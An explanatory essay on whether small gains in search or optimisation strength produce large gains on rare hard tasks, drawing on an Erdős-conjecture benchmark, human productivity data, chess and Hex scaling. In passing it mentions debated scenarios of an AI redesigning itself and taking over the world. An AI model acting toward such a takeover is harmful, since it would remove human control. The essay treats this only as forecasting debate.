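# Whether small gains in search power bring large gains on the hardest tasks

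## What the question means: search, optimisation strength and rare tasks

Many of the strongest AI systems work at least partly by search, in which they produce many candidate moves, answers, programs or proofs, test them, and keep the best. Chess programs have done this for decades, and language models that write mathematical proofs now do it too. It is unclear how much a modest general improvement in such a system helps on the hardest tasks. The system might get a little better at them, or it might go from never solving them to solving them regularly. Much of the evidence comes from elite mathematics, because success there is rare and a computer can check a proof written in the right form.

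A test that the research institute Epoch AI published in September 2026 illustrates the puzzle. Thomas Bloom, a Manchester mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures still open in August that he judged most interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five language models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the other three models resolved none.

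One of the two was problem 126, which concerns the number of primes that divide at least one of the sums formed by adding n different whole numbers in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that this number must grow at least in proportion to log n, and Erdős later asked several times for any improvement. Astra proved that it grows at least in proportion to the square root of n, which increases much faster than log n.

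The two models are hard to tell apart on ordinary work. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives both a score of 53 on an index that combines office tasks, coding, general knowledge and science. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 on the institute's Capabilities Index. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty Epoch AI gives for recent models, which is about three points either way. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that their successors were again nearly level in late November.

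The comparison is imperfect because the models are alike only overall. Astra set a record on the mathematical part of Epoch's index and trails Fable 5.1 on software. Two solved conjectures against zero is also a very small count. If both models had the same small chance of solving each conjecture and solved two between them, Astra would have solved both about one time in four. But repeat runs make luck a poor explanation, at least for these two problems. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300, while Fable 5.1 failed in its one attempt at each.

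The first model to solve a problem may not be the only one that can. After two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem in another of Epoch's collections of open problems, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that three other models could solve it at least some of the time.

### How a search-based system works

A basic search generates candidates, evaluates them, keeps the promising ones and repeats until time or money runs out. A chess program, for example, lists the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each, and so on several moves deep. It scores the positions it reaches, drops lines that the opponent can refute, and looks further down the rest. When its time runs low, it plays the move with the best result against good replies.

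A language model can search in a cruder way. It picks each word partly at random, so running the same question a hundred times gives many different answers. To choose among them, the system can run candidate programs against tests, take the most common answer, or have another model score the answers.

Proof search adds a stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. In the Erdős test, each model worked in a sealed environment with Lean, a text editor, algebra software and an offline store of 476,000 mathematics papers. It continued until its proof or disproof passed or it reached the limit. A separate program accepted a submission only if it proved exactly the given statement from the permitted axioms. This yes-or-no check removes the need to trust the model. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches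 the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI announced ten such results in August.

This certainty takes a lot of work to obtain. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof about unit distances that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A model can therefore find the right argument and still score zero because it fails to formalise it. Lean also gives little guidance along the way, since it can confirm that a step is valid but not that the step helps to complete the proof. A chess program's scores are often wrong, but they give some indication of which moves are promising.

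### A better generator or a larger budget

The generator is the part of the system that proposes candidates, such as a language model or a chess program's move chooser. The search budget is how many candidates, steps, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or dollars the system may use on one problem. A better generator or a larger budget raises optimisation strength, meaning how improbable a result the system can reach.

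The Erdős test gives a little evidence on the effects of a better model and a larger budget. With the budget fixed at $300, replacing OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the number of conjectures resolved from zero to two. Astra then exceeded that budget by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the meter used Sol's, and Astra's unsuccessful attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. With the extra spending, Astra produced one more result, a disproof of problem 1 at $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the official score. They also made further attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets. Total spending rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000, and the number of conjectures resolved rose from two to five. Spending therefore grew about elevenfold while results grew two and a half times, but the comparison is rough because the setup varied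 and some of the money went on problems that Astra had already solved.

A larger search budget and a better generator need not bring the same returns. A larger budget increases the number of tries but not the chance that each one succeeds, so its effect is fairly predictable, and it doesn't help if that chance is zero. A better generator changes the chance itself. On a hard problem that change could be 10% or a thousandfold, and we can't tell which from the model's score on ordinary problems. It is therefore consistent to believe that returns are steep for better generators and diminishing for larger budgets. The costs also differ, because a developer pays for a better generator once, in training, but pays for search again on every problem.

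### Bits, attempts and verifiers

One way to measure optimisation strength is in bits. LessWrong's *Optimization*, an entry on a discussion forum for rationality and AI, bases the measure on the probability p that an unguided process would do as well or better. A result then represents log₂(1/p) bits of optimisation. The best of 1,024 random tries represents 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million result represents 19.9. Doubling the number of random tries adds one bit.

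The entry warns that one often can't apply the mathematics directly. For proofs, the number of bits depends on what counts as a random try, because random strings of symbols almost never prove anything but a trained model's drafts sometimes do. The simplest convention is to measure against the model's own typical draft. The best of 1,024 drafts is then 10 bits better, however skilled the model already is. Optimisation strength also depends on the domain. An earlier version of the LessWrong entry gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that had high optimisation power in chess and almost none anywhere else.

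Statisticians would more often use the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread. In a normal distribution, about 1 result in 740 lies more than 3 SD above the mean, in the tail that contains the rare best performances. Selection reaches the tail easily if candidates are easy to generate. Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, compares one random draw with the largest of many. A single draw is more than 4 SD above the mean about 0.003% of the time (his figure of 0.006% counts both ends of the distribution), while the largest of a million draws is almost certain to be.

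Researchers measure success over repeated attempts at a problem with a right answer using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If the single-attempt rate, pass@1, is p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@10 of about 10% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Astra proved problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, in one attempt out of three. If its true rate is one third, its pass@3 is about 70%, but three attempts are far too few to estimate the rate precisely.

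Coverage is the share of problems in a set that at least one of k attempts solves. Astra's coverage of the 68 conjectures was 3% with one attempt each and 7% across all the attempts Epoch made.

Search helps only if a verifier can recognise the correct candidate. The verifier may be anything from a learned scoring model to a formal proof checker. Suppose one candidate in 100 is correct, and the verifier always passes it but also passes 2% of the wrong ones. About two wrong candidates then pass, so a system that picks at random among those that passed is right only about one time in three. If the verifier is Lean, which rejects invalid proofs, one correct proof among the candidates is enough.

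### Rare tasks, and what counts as a large gain

On the tasks at issue, few people or few attempts succeed, and partial success is worth little. In January 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems in which 1 to 2% succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. On Bloom's harder selection, Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never solved.

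A task that is rarely solved isn't always very hard. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and forgotten by mathematicians, and that the solutions slightly modified known techniques. He chose the 68 problems in the test partly to avoid such cases. How rare success is also changes over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

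Partial credit makes a big difference to scores. On a test of office workflows run by Artificial Analysis, Astra scores 68.5% when each completed objective earns credit and 41.6% when only a fully completed workflow counts. The Erdős test, which uses open conjectures, gives no partial credit, even for results that mathematicians value, such as a proof that one conjecture implies another famous one.

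Whether a gain is "modest" or "large" depends on the scale. Suppose that a task needs a candidate which the generator produces once in a million tries, and that a laboratory raises the budget from 100,000 tries to a million:

| Scale | 100,000 tries | 1,000,000 tries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (the level that one try in that many exceeds) | 4.26 | 4.75 | up 11% |
| Bits of optimisation | 16.6 | 19.9 | up 20% |
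| Compute spent on search | 1 unit | 10 units | 10 times |
| Probability of success | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| Expected value, if a solution is worth $1 million and a near miss nothing | $95,000 | $632,000 | 6.6 times |

If strength is measured in SD and results in dollars, an 11% gain in strength brings a more than sixfold gain in results. Measured against spending on compute, the same change is a less than tenfold return on a tenfold increase. A claim about steep or diminishing returns therefore means little unless we know what is on each axis. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so researchers use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted to count a more efficient method as more compute.

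Real indices have the same problem. Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and cautions that other quantities need not be linear in it. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relationship still held, the two-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra would correspond to a time horizon about a third longer. On the Erdős conjectures, the same gap separates 0% from 3%, which is a small increase in percentage points but an infinite one as a ratio.

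Scores on a single benchmark also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as the index rises, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time while its score on a hard benchmark stays near 0%, and then the score can rise quickly.

Most people who have thought about the question take one of three positions. The steep view is that a small gain in optimisation strength brings a large gain on rare hard tasks. The diminishing-returns view is that each further gain on those tasks requires a growing multiple of search or compute. The discounting view is that much of the apparent gain comes from how people select, report, pay for or measure the results.

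## The view that a small gain in search power buys a large gain at the top

Much of the support for the steep view comes from comparing mathematicians. Its proponents estimate that the best mathematicians get about a thousand times as much done as average ones. They place the average mathematician about 3 SD above the general population in mathematical ability and the very best about 6 SD above. Human ability runs from roughly 6 SD below the mean to 6 SD above it, so the thousandfold gap fits into a quarter of the range. Yet the best and the average mathematicians have brains of about the same size, neurons that run at about the same speed, and nearly the same genes. The proponents infer that small differences in how a brain works can produce enormous differences in what it achieves.

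They likewise expect that once an AI system is about as able as a human expert, a little more optimisation will make it far better than any human. Developers might not even notice when the system passes human level, because that level covers such a narrow range of ability.

The thousandfold figure is an informal estimate. One defender explains it as how much longer an average mathematician would need to reproduce the work of Terence Tao, one of the most accomplished mathematicians alive, starting from what Tao knew at the time. That definition is clear, but the experiment it describes would be hard to run.

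### Yudkowsky's curve and the Einstein comparison

The more general question of how much intelligence each unit of optimisation produces goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, and compared the possibilities to a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is slightly below 1 and grows by itself if k is slightly above 1. An AI's self-improvement might stall or run away in the same way. Yudkowsky offered the reactor only as an illustration and took his evidence from human evolution.

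If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the one before, evolution should have slowed sharply as our ancestors became cleverer. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this comparison is very oversimplified.

Yudkowsky also argues from the size of the brain. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation makes neurons more efficient, evolution can either shrink the brain to save energy or use the same energy for more thinking. If more thinking had been nearly useless, brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy for most of the time they were growing. He concludes that natural selection gained intelligence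 at a constant or somewhat improving rate.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that gains in intelligence always require exponentially more resources. It is much weaker evidence of how steep the curve is, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He notes that John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person they had met, was far more than twice as productive as an average person, though his brain was not twice the size. But he takes this to mean that something other than brain size made the difference.

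Another difficulty is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may be a one-time gain from language. Talking lets humans accumulate knowledge across billions of people and many generations, and no single brain could have reached the Moon. If language accounts for most of the advantage, making a mind slightly cleverer may not bring another gain of the same size. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only begun to benefit from communication. AI systems, for example, could copy a complete skill from one to another, which people can't do.

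The steep view doesn't require self-improvement, however. A better model could be much better at hard mathematics without ever redesigning itself. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay on AI forecasting, argues for this version using the example of Albert Einstein, who in 1905 proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, and introduced special relativity while working full time in a patent office. The essay compares a person 6.4 SD above the mean, roughly Einstein, with one 5.4 SD above, roughly a great physics professor. Doubling a model's training compute seems like a bigger change than this 1 SD difference, yet it might not raise a model from the professor's level to Einstein's. The essay concludes that either abilities cascade near the level of genius or human brains gain more from a given improvement than today's language models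 do.

But 6.4 SD is much rarer than 5.4 SD, even though the two are only one SD apart. In a normal distribution, about one person in 30 million is more than 5.4 SD above the mean, and about one in 13 billion is more than 6.4 SD above, which is over 400 times as rare. One more SD may be a slight change in the design of a brain and still take a great deal of luck or selection to obtain.

### Why a small edge might multiply

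One explanation is that small advantages compound over long tasks. If so, a modest gain in what a model can do in a single attempt (its one-shot capability) may bring a huge gain in what it can do in a long workflow with no limit on tokens (its asymptotic capability). Similarly, someone one standard deviation more intelligent may not stand out over a few minutes but may get much further over several years.

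Suppose a proof takes 500 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof in 0.7% of attempts. If its accuracy rises to 99.5%, an improvement that would barely show on a short test, it completes the proof in 8.2% of attempts, about twelve times as often.

This mechanism supports the claim that the stronger model needs fewer attempts more clearly than the claim that it can solve tasks the weaker one never could. With unlimited attempts and a perfect verifier, both models eventually succeed, the weaker one after about 150 attempts on average and the stronger one after about 12. A task is permanently out of the weaker model's reach only if the model cannot produce some necessary step or cannot recognise when it has gone wrong. Both seem plausible on research problems, but neither follows from the multiplication.

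Another explanation applies especially to mathematics, where a result earns credit only if it is new and everyone starts from the same published literature. A mathematician who can see slightly further into abstract structures than everyone else will find that all the results in that extra range are new. The rest must work on neglected parts of areas that others have already explored, and much of their work will look derivative.

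Suppose, with made-up numbers, that mathematicians have published every result up to a difficulty of 100. A person who can reach 99 has almost nothing new to publish, a person who can reach 101 has one unit of new results, and a person who can reach 110 has ten. The person who can reach 110 has 9% more reach than the person who can reach 101, but ten times as much to publish.

Under the reach argument, a small gap in ability can produce a thousandfold gap in output, but the size of the gap in output also depends on where everyone else has stopped. If others extend the literature to 109, the mathematician who can reach 110 has only one unit left. An AI system that passed the best humans for the first time might therefore produce a burst of new results, then slow to the rate at which its own reach grows.

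A commenter on the Einstein essay similarly objected that being somewhat more insightful than everyone else looks spectacular at the frontier by definition, and that this is almost no evidence of absolute capability. The objection applies strongly to any measure that counts only new results. It applies less to the definition based on reproducing Tao's work, which gives no credit for being first, but we can only guess at the size of the gap under that definition.

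The reach argument was originally a reason to treat mathematics as an exception. Progress in technology and engineering mostly doesn't depend on new abstract mathematics, and most scientific, commercial and persuasive work requires repeated feedback from the real world, which a cleverer system can't replace by reasoning alone. Defenders of the steep view answer that programmers and hackers also differ enormously in ability, and that finding security vulnerabilities is at least as worrying as proving theorems. But a program can be tested in seconds, so computer security may be closer to mathematics than to most other work.

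### One gap on two scales

If we take the thousandfold figure at face value, how steep the gain is depends on how we measure the input. The table spreads the gain evenly over 3 SD, so output rises by a factor of 10 for each SD, which is steep by ordinary standards. But each further SD is harder to obtain. Around one person in 740 is more than 3 SD above the mean, and around one in a billion is more than 6 SD above, so finding someone above 6 SD takes about 1.4 million times as much selection as finding someone above 3 SD.

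| Step | How much rarer | Extra bits of selection | Gain in output | Gain in output for each tenfold increase in selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From +3 to +4 SD | 43 times | 5.4 | 10 times | 4.1 times |
| From +4 to +5 SD | 110 times | 6.8 | 10 times | 3.1 times |
| From +5 to +6 SD | 291 times | 8.2 | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| From +3 to +6 SD | 1.4 million times | 20.4 | 1,000 times | 3.1 times |

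About 20 bits of selection therefore bring about 10 bits of output. Output grows roughly as the square root of the amount of selection, and each further tenfold increase in the number of people drawn adds less than the last. The fact that proponents cite as evidence of steep returns therefore also implies diminishing returns if the only way to improve is to draw more people at random and keep the best.

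A larger search budget helps only in that way, whereas a better generator may shift the whole distribution of candidates upwards. The important question for the steep view is how many standard deviations a laboratory gains for the money it spends.

### What ten times the compute might buy

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates how much a tenfold increase in effective compute would improve systems already about as good as top human professionals. The author guesses that the laboratory could get three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times as high within a profession. A system that had matched the 1,000th-best software engineer would then match the 50th-best. Once a system is better than everyone, the author imagines a larger pool of people, so that a tenfold improvement on first place would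 mean matching the best person found on ten Earths.

A 20-fold improvement in rank can mean much less than a 20-fold increase in output. Moving from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000 is a gain of about 0.8 SD. If each SD multiplies output by ten, as the thousandfold claim implies, output rises about sixfold. The same improvement adds less when it starts from a higher rank. Moving from one in a million to one in 20 million is a gain of only 0.57 SD, which raises output less than fourfold.

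On these numbers, the quality of the work rises less than the compute. If the extra copies and speed multiply the total, the sixfold gain becomes about 24-fold, more than the increase in compute. But three copies of a system that can't solve a problem may not solve it either, so the sixfold figure is often the relevant one for rare, hard tasks.

The author prefers another model, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 SD, however good the system already is. If each SD multiplies output by ten, each tenfold increase in effective compute would multiply output by about 16. He thinks AI systems might increase effective compute a millionfold in the first year after they take over AI research, which would add 7.2 SD.

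Much of his evidence comes from exams where the spread of human scores is known. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 SD on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, 1.2 SD on the LSAT and 1.9 SD on AP calculus. The average gain was 1.2 SD, and he estimates that GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. He also finds that OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about 1 SD in competitive programming and on a US mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

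These are gains on exams that thousands of students sit every year, and they might not continue at the top of a research field. The author expects the 1.2 SD model to overestimate the pace of improvement near the best humans and the rank model to underestimate it beyond them. He cites Go as a reason to expect more improvement beyond the human range, because he thinks a program built with today's resources would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

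Other comparisons give much higher numbers but are less reliable. For example, people whose brains are 1 SD larger score about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. Since 1 SD of brain size is about 12%, a tenfold increase amounts to 20 SDs of brain size, or 6 SD of IQ. This extrapolates from small differences between healthy people to a brain ten times the normal size, and people with larger brains may also have other advantages, such as fewer harmful mutations. Redwood Research gives the estimate little weight.

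The author also warns that results do not always track ability. The best AI researchers seem to be far more productive than the median researcher at a large AI company, so he doesn't expect returns to ability to diminish immediately above the level of the best human. But he thinks they may diminish sharply soon after that, and differences among humans provide no evidence about whether they will.

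### How much mathematicians and scientists differ

The estimates so far all depend on the thousandfold figure, so it should be compared with data. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review Daniel and Todd wrote to help organisations decide whom to recruit, has the most useful collection. They found that in fields where a few people contribute a disproportionate share (a heavy tail), the top 1% account for about 4% to over 80% of the total. Start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator are at the high end. In simpler jobs, such as cooking or delivering mail, the top 1% account for 3 to 3.7%.

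In science, the top 1% account for between 4% and 26% of the total, depending on what is counted. The table gives the output of unusually productive people as a multiple of the median in the same group. The figures come from curves that researchers fitted to the data, so those for one person in 10,000 can extend beyond the observed range. The bottom row shows what would follow from the thousandfold claim if mathematicians were exactly the people more than 3 SD above the mean and each further SD multiplied their output by ten.

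| Group and measure | Best 1 in 100 | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in jobs such as cooking, output | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Scientists with long careers, papers | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Mathematicians with at least 133 publications, papers | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| Scientists with long careers, citations | 7.5 | 14 | 25 |
| Frequently cited authors in *Nature*, citations divided among co-authors | 16 | 80 | 400 |
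| Prediction from the thousandfold claim | 10 | 31 | 87 |

The claim predicts more variation than we see in numbers of papers or in career citations, but less than we see in citations to work in *Nature*, so it is not absurd. But these scientific measures differ from each other by a factor of almost 50 at one person in 10,000, so they can't confirm the figure. Mathematicians' papers follow a curve on which output doubles with each tenfold increase in rarity. Extending that curve to one mathematician in a million would give about 50 times the median, far below a thousand.

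Counting papers probably understates the differences, because one paper can matter more than a hundred others. But citation counts probably overstate them, since researchers tend to cite the same well-known paper even if the next best is almost as good. A slight advantage in quality can therefore bring a large advantage in citations. The same thing happens with books. Among successful novelists, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median author, but few people would conclude that they write 25 times as well.

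If we pick out the top scientists after they have succeeded, we pick people who were able, prolific and lucky. Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate the three with a model that Daniel and Todd describe in detail. Sinatra's team used more than 450,000 physics papers published between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 scientists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. They treated the citations to each paper as the product of the scientist's ability, which stays the same throughout a career, and luck, which varies from paper to paper. Total citations also depend on how many papers the scientist writes.

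In this model, the most able scientist in 10,000 gets 5.5 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist, while the luckiest paper in 10,000 gets 36 times as many as the median paper. Luck therefore matters much more than ability for a single paper, but it largely averages out over a career, and differences in ability account for most of the difference in total citations. Without differences in ability, the model failed to fit the data, and scientists' early papers helped to predict how many citations their later ones would get.

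Lasting personal differences give the steep view some support, but they are much smaller than a thousandfold. One SD of ability among these physicists multiplies citations per paper by about 1.6, not 10. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the steep view, because physicists with long careers are a narrow group, and 1 SD among them may be only a fraction of an SD in the general population. If they were all the people above +3 SD, for example, 1 SD within the group would be about 0.27 SD in the general population, and a factor of 1.6 for 0.27 SD corresponds to a factor of 5 to 6 for a full SD. But physicists aren't selected purely on one kind of ability, so that is closer to an upper bound than a best estimate.

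Career totals vary more than any of the factors behind them, partly because those factors multiply. Someone twice as good as a colleague at each of ten things, such as finding problems, spotting errors and finishing papers, would produce 1,024 times as much, but few people are that much better at everything. If two independent factors each vary as much as IQ scores do, with a standard deviation equal to 15% of the mean, the top 1% of people account for only about 1.6% of the total. A large gap requires many factors, wide variation in each, or a common ability that improves them all. A generally better language model might improve them all, which is one reason to take the steep view seriously even if typical differences between people are modest.

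Critics also suggest that the human gap may exist because top mathematicians work on more important problems and have better colleagues, and because people spend years learning different things. Defenders reply that these advantages could hardly add up to a factor of a thousand, and that the best mathematicians are often less specialised than their peers. Critics answer that specialisation may begin in childhood, when the mix of skills the brain will develop is not yet fixed. Children who learn to read early, for instance, tend to be worse at recognising faces.

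Neither side has numbers for how much the choice of problems contributes to the difference between Tao and an average mathematician, but even a factor of five or ten would matter for the comparison with AI. A test that gives every model the same list of conjectures doesn't measure skill at choosing problems, so its results would leave out that part of the difference.

### Selecting a genius and training one

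The human evidence also comes from selection rather than training. Picking the most productive of a million mathematicians applies 20 bits of optimisation directly to lifetime output. A laboratory can't train a million models, wait 40 years and keep the one with the best career. It trains its models to predict text or to solve problems with known answers, and hopes this carries over to research.

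Selecting a good result can be much easier than training a model to produce one every time. A handful of samples from a language model often includes one that is much more coherent than usual, whereas getting from GPT-2 to GPT-3 cost millions of dollars. Similarly, we could easily pick the kindest person out of a thousand without knowing how to make the other 999 equally kind.

Defenders reply that a simple test could pick out a mathematician like Terence Tao, because he would do much better than most mathematicians on an ordinary set of mathematics problems. They argue that even crude training on such a set should therefore move a model in the right direction, at least if the model is already a competent general problem-solver. They concede that this might not work on a weaker model, and that the gain from added search power can vary with the level of ability.

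The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, provides a rough test of this reply. Daniel and Todd cite a 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaulé, who compared contestants' scores with their later careers. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. So a simple test of problem-solving predicts research output even among some of the best students in their countries.

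The effect is modest, though. Going from zero to a perfect score of 42 would multiply publications by about 3 and citations by about 6, if the percentages compound over the whole range. A thousandfold gain in citations would require more than 150 points. The study probably understates the importance of mathematical ability, because six problems over two days measure it imperfectly and all the contestants are already far above average. But a laboratory faces a similar difficulty whenever its training problems measure research ability imperfectly.

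We can roughly estimate the loss from the correlation between test scores and research ability. If the correlation is 0.5, a person who scores 3 SD higher on the test is on average 1.5 SD higher in ability. If each SD of ability multiplies output by ten, a gain of 1.5 SD multiplies it by about 32, while a gain of 3 SD would multiply it by 1,000. Formal proof checkers may reduce the loss in mathematics, because developers can reward a model for finding valid proofs and not only for matching known answers, but they don't help decide which theorems are worth proving.

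AI may also have fewer easy improvements left than people do. There was little evolutionary pressure on our ancestors to be good at abstract physics, so a small change in a human brain might greatly improve that skill. A commenter on *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* points out that AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning. If Einstein's advantage came from a lucky change of this kind, developers who have already searched for good settings shouldn't expect a similar jump. The commenter isn't sure that this explanation is right. Someone else replies that, even if it is, developers might still get a jump by tuning a model for a task that nobody had considered.

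Opponents of the steep view also point to AI systems that passed through the human range slowly. Programs took about ten years to go from roughly human level to better than human at diagnosing the eye disease diabetic retinopathy, and chess programs improved steadily for decades before they beat the world's best players. Defenders answer that these programs are narrow tools, and that their progress reflects how much work people put into them, not how a general problem-solver improves. That reply has some force for programs that classify photographs of the eye, but it is weaker for chess programs, which do search, though only for chess moves.

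## The view that returns to search diminish

Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power that chess programs used grew about a hundred-million-fold. Over those decades they beat stronger and stronger amateurs, then masters, and then the world champion. People who hold the diminishing-returns view expect most hard tasks to go this way. They think each equal improvement in results requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If one improvement takes ten times as much compute, the next takes ten times as much again, so even exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. An AI system would move gradually through the human range, and would match good mathematicians for some time before it matched the best.

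The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, is the best-known opponent of his position. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as agriculture and industry did, with many people improving many technologies over decades. He compared the alternative, in which one laboratory's AI redesigns itself and takes over the world, to the plot of a super-villain comic. In a passage that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson argues that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance. Others add that useful ideas in computer science have mostly been small and numerous, so a single secret algorithm that caused an enormous jump would be unprecedented in the field.

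Hanson's argument is mainly about how AI research progresses across the economy, so we can't learn from it how much one system gains from a larger search. Board games provide better evidence, because researchers can change the amount of search and count the wins.

### What more search buys in chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above their opponent has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

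The number of positions a chess program must consider grows quickly as it looks further ahead. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, the program must consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Good programs reduce this number by skipping most of the bad moves, but each extra move of depth still multiplies it.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the playing strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. In Go, the gain from a tenfold increase was 246 points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure for chess, 200 points per tenfold increase, when it planned the hardware to beat Garry Kasparov.

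These figures overstate the effect of hardware alone, because the later programs also had better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess strength, but acknowledge that this figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use that power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which pits old and new versions of the program Stockfish against each other, attributes only 30 to 50% of recent progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms. Another test suggests that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, several years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer.

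A cleaner experiment keeps the program the same and changes only the search. In 2013 a tester named Laskos had the program Houdini 3 play thousands of games against itself, with one side searching twice as many positions per move as the other. These are six of his eleven comparisons:

| Positions searched per move | Elo gain | Score of the side that searched more | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
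| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 85% | 16% |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 | 77% | 27% |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 156 | 71% | 38% |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 134 | 68% | 47% |
| 2 million against 1 million | 93 | 63% | 57% |
| 4 million against 2 million | 79 | 61% | 61% |

Together, the eleven doublings increased the number of positions searched about 2,000-fold and raised the rating by 1,920 points, almost as much as the gap between a beginner and Carlsen. But the first five doublings added 1,207 points and the last five only 557. The gains shrank faster than the basic diminishing-returns view predicts, since under that view each doubling should add the same amount.

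Houdini may have been running out of room to improve. Laskos estimated that a perfect player would be about 1,700 points above it, and two very strong players draw most of their games however much better one of them is. But draws can't fully explain the diminishing returns, because even without them, the side that searched more won 11 games for each loss at the smallest budgets and only 3.6 at the largest. Alternatively, search itself may run into a limit even when the program is still far from perfect.

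### Training and search in Hex

Researchers can test this view with the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are simple, and a researcher can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network then learns from games it plays against itself using the search. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play each other. He also compared the best ones with a program that plays perfectly on these board sizes, so he knew how far each version was from perfect play.

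At first, the models played no better than random, and more training brought no visible improvement. Their ratings then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute until they approached perfect play. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed to improve on random play by 4 and the compute needed for perfect play by 7. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore took about 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board.

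Jones had wondered whether performance would jump suddenly, which might mean that a model had discovered some key idea. He found no such jumps, although he cautions that this might be peculiar to Hex. The smooth curves support the claim that systems climb through a range of ability. But a developer who looked only at the 9×9 board would have seen a long period of no progress followed by a fast rise, even though the training had not changed.

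Jones then took trained models and varied how much they searched during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each model's rating followed an S-shaped curve, so more search helped a great deal for a while and then very little. Weak models levelled off far below perfect play, so the limit on how well the game can be played does not fully explain the flattening. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a smooth curve to some of the same data and found that results from smaller searches accurately predicted results from larger ones.

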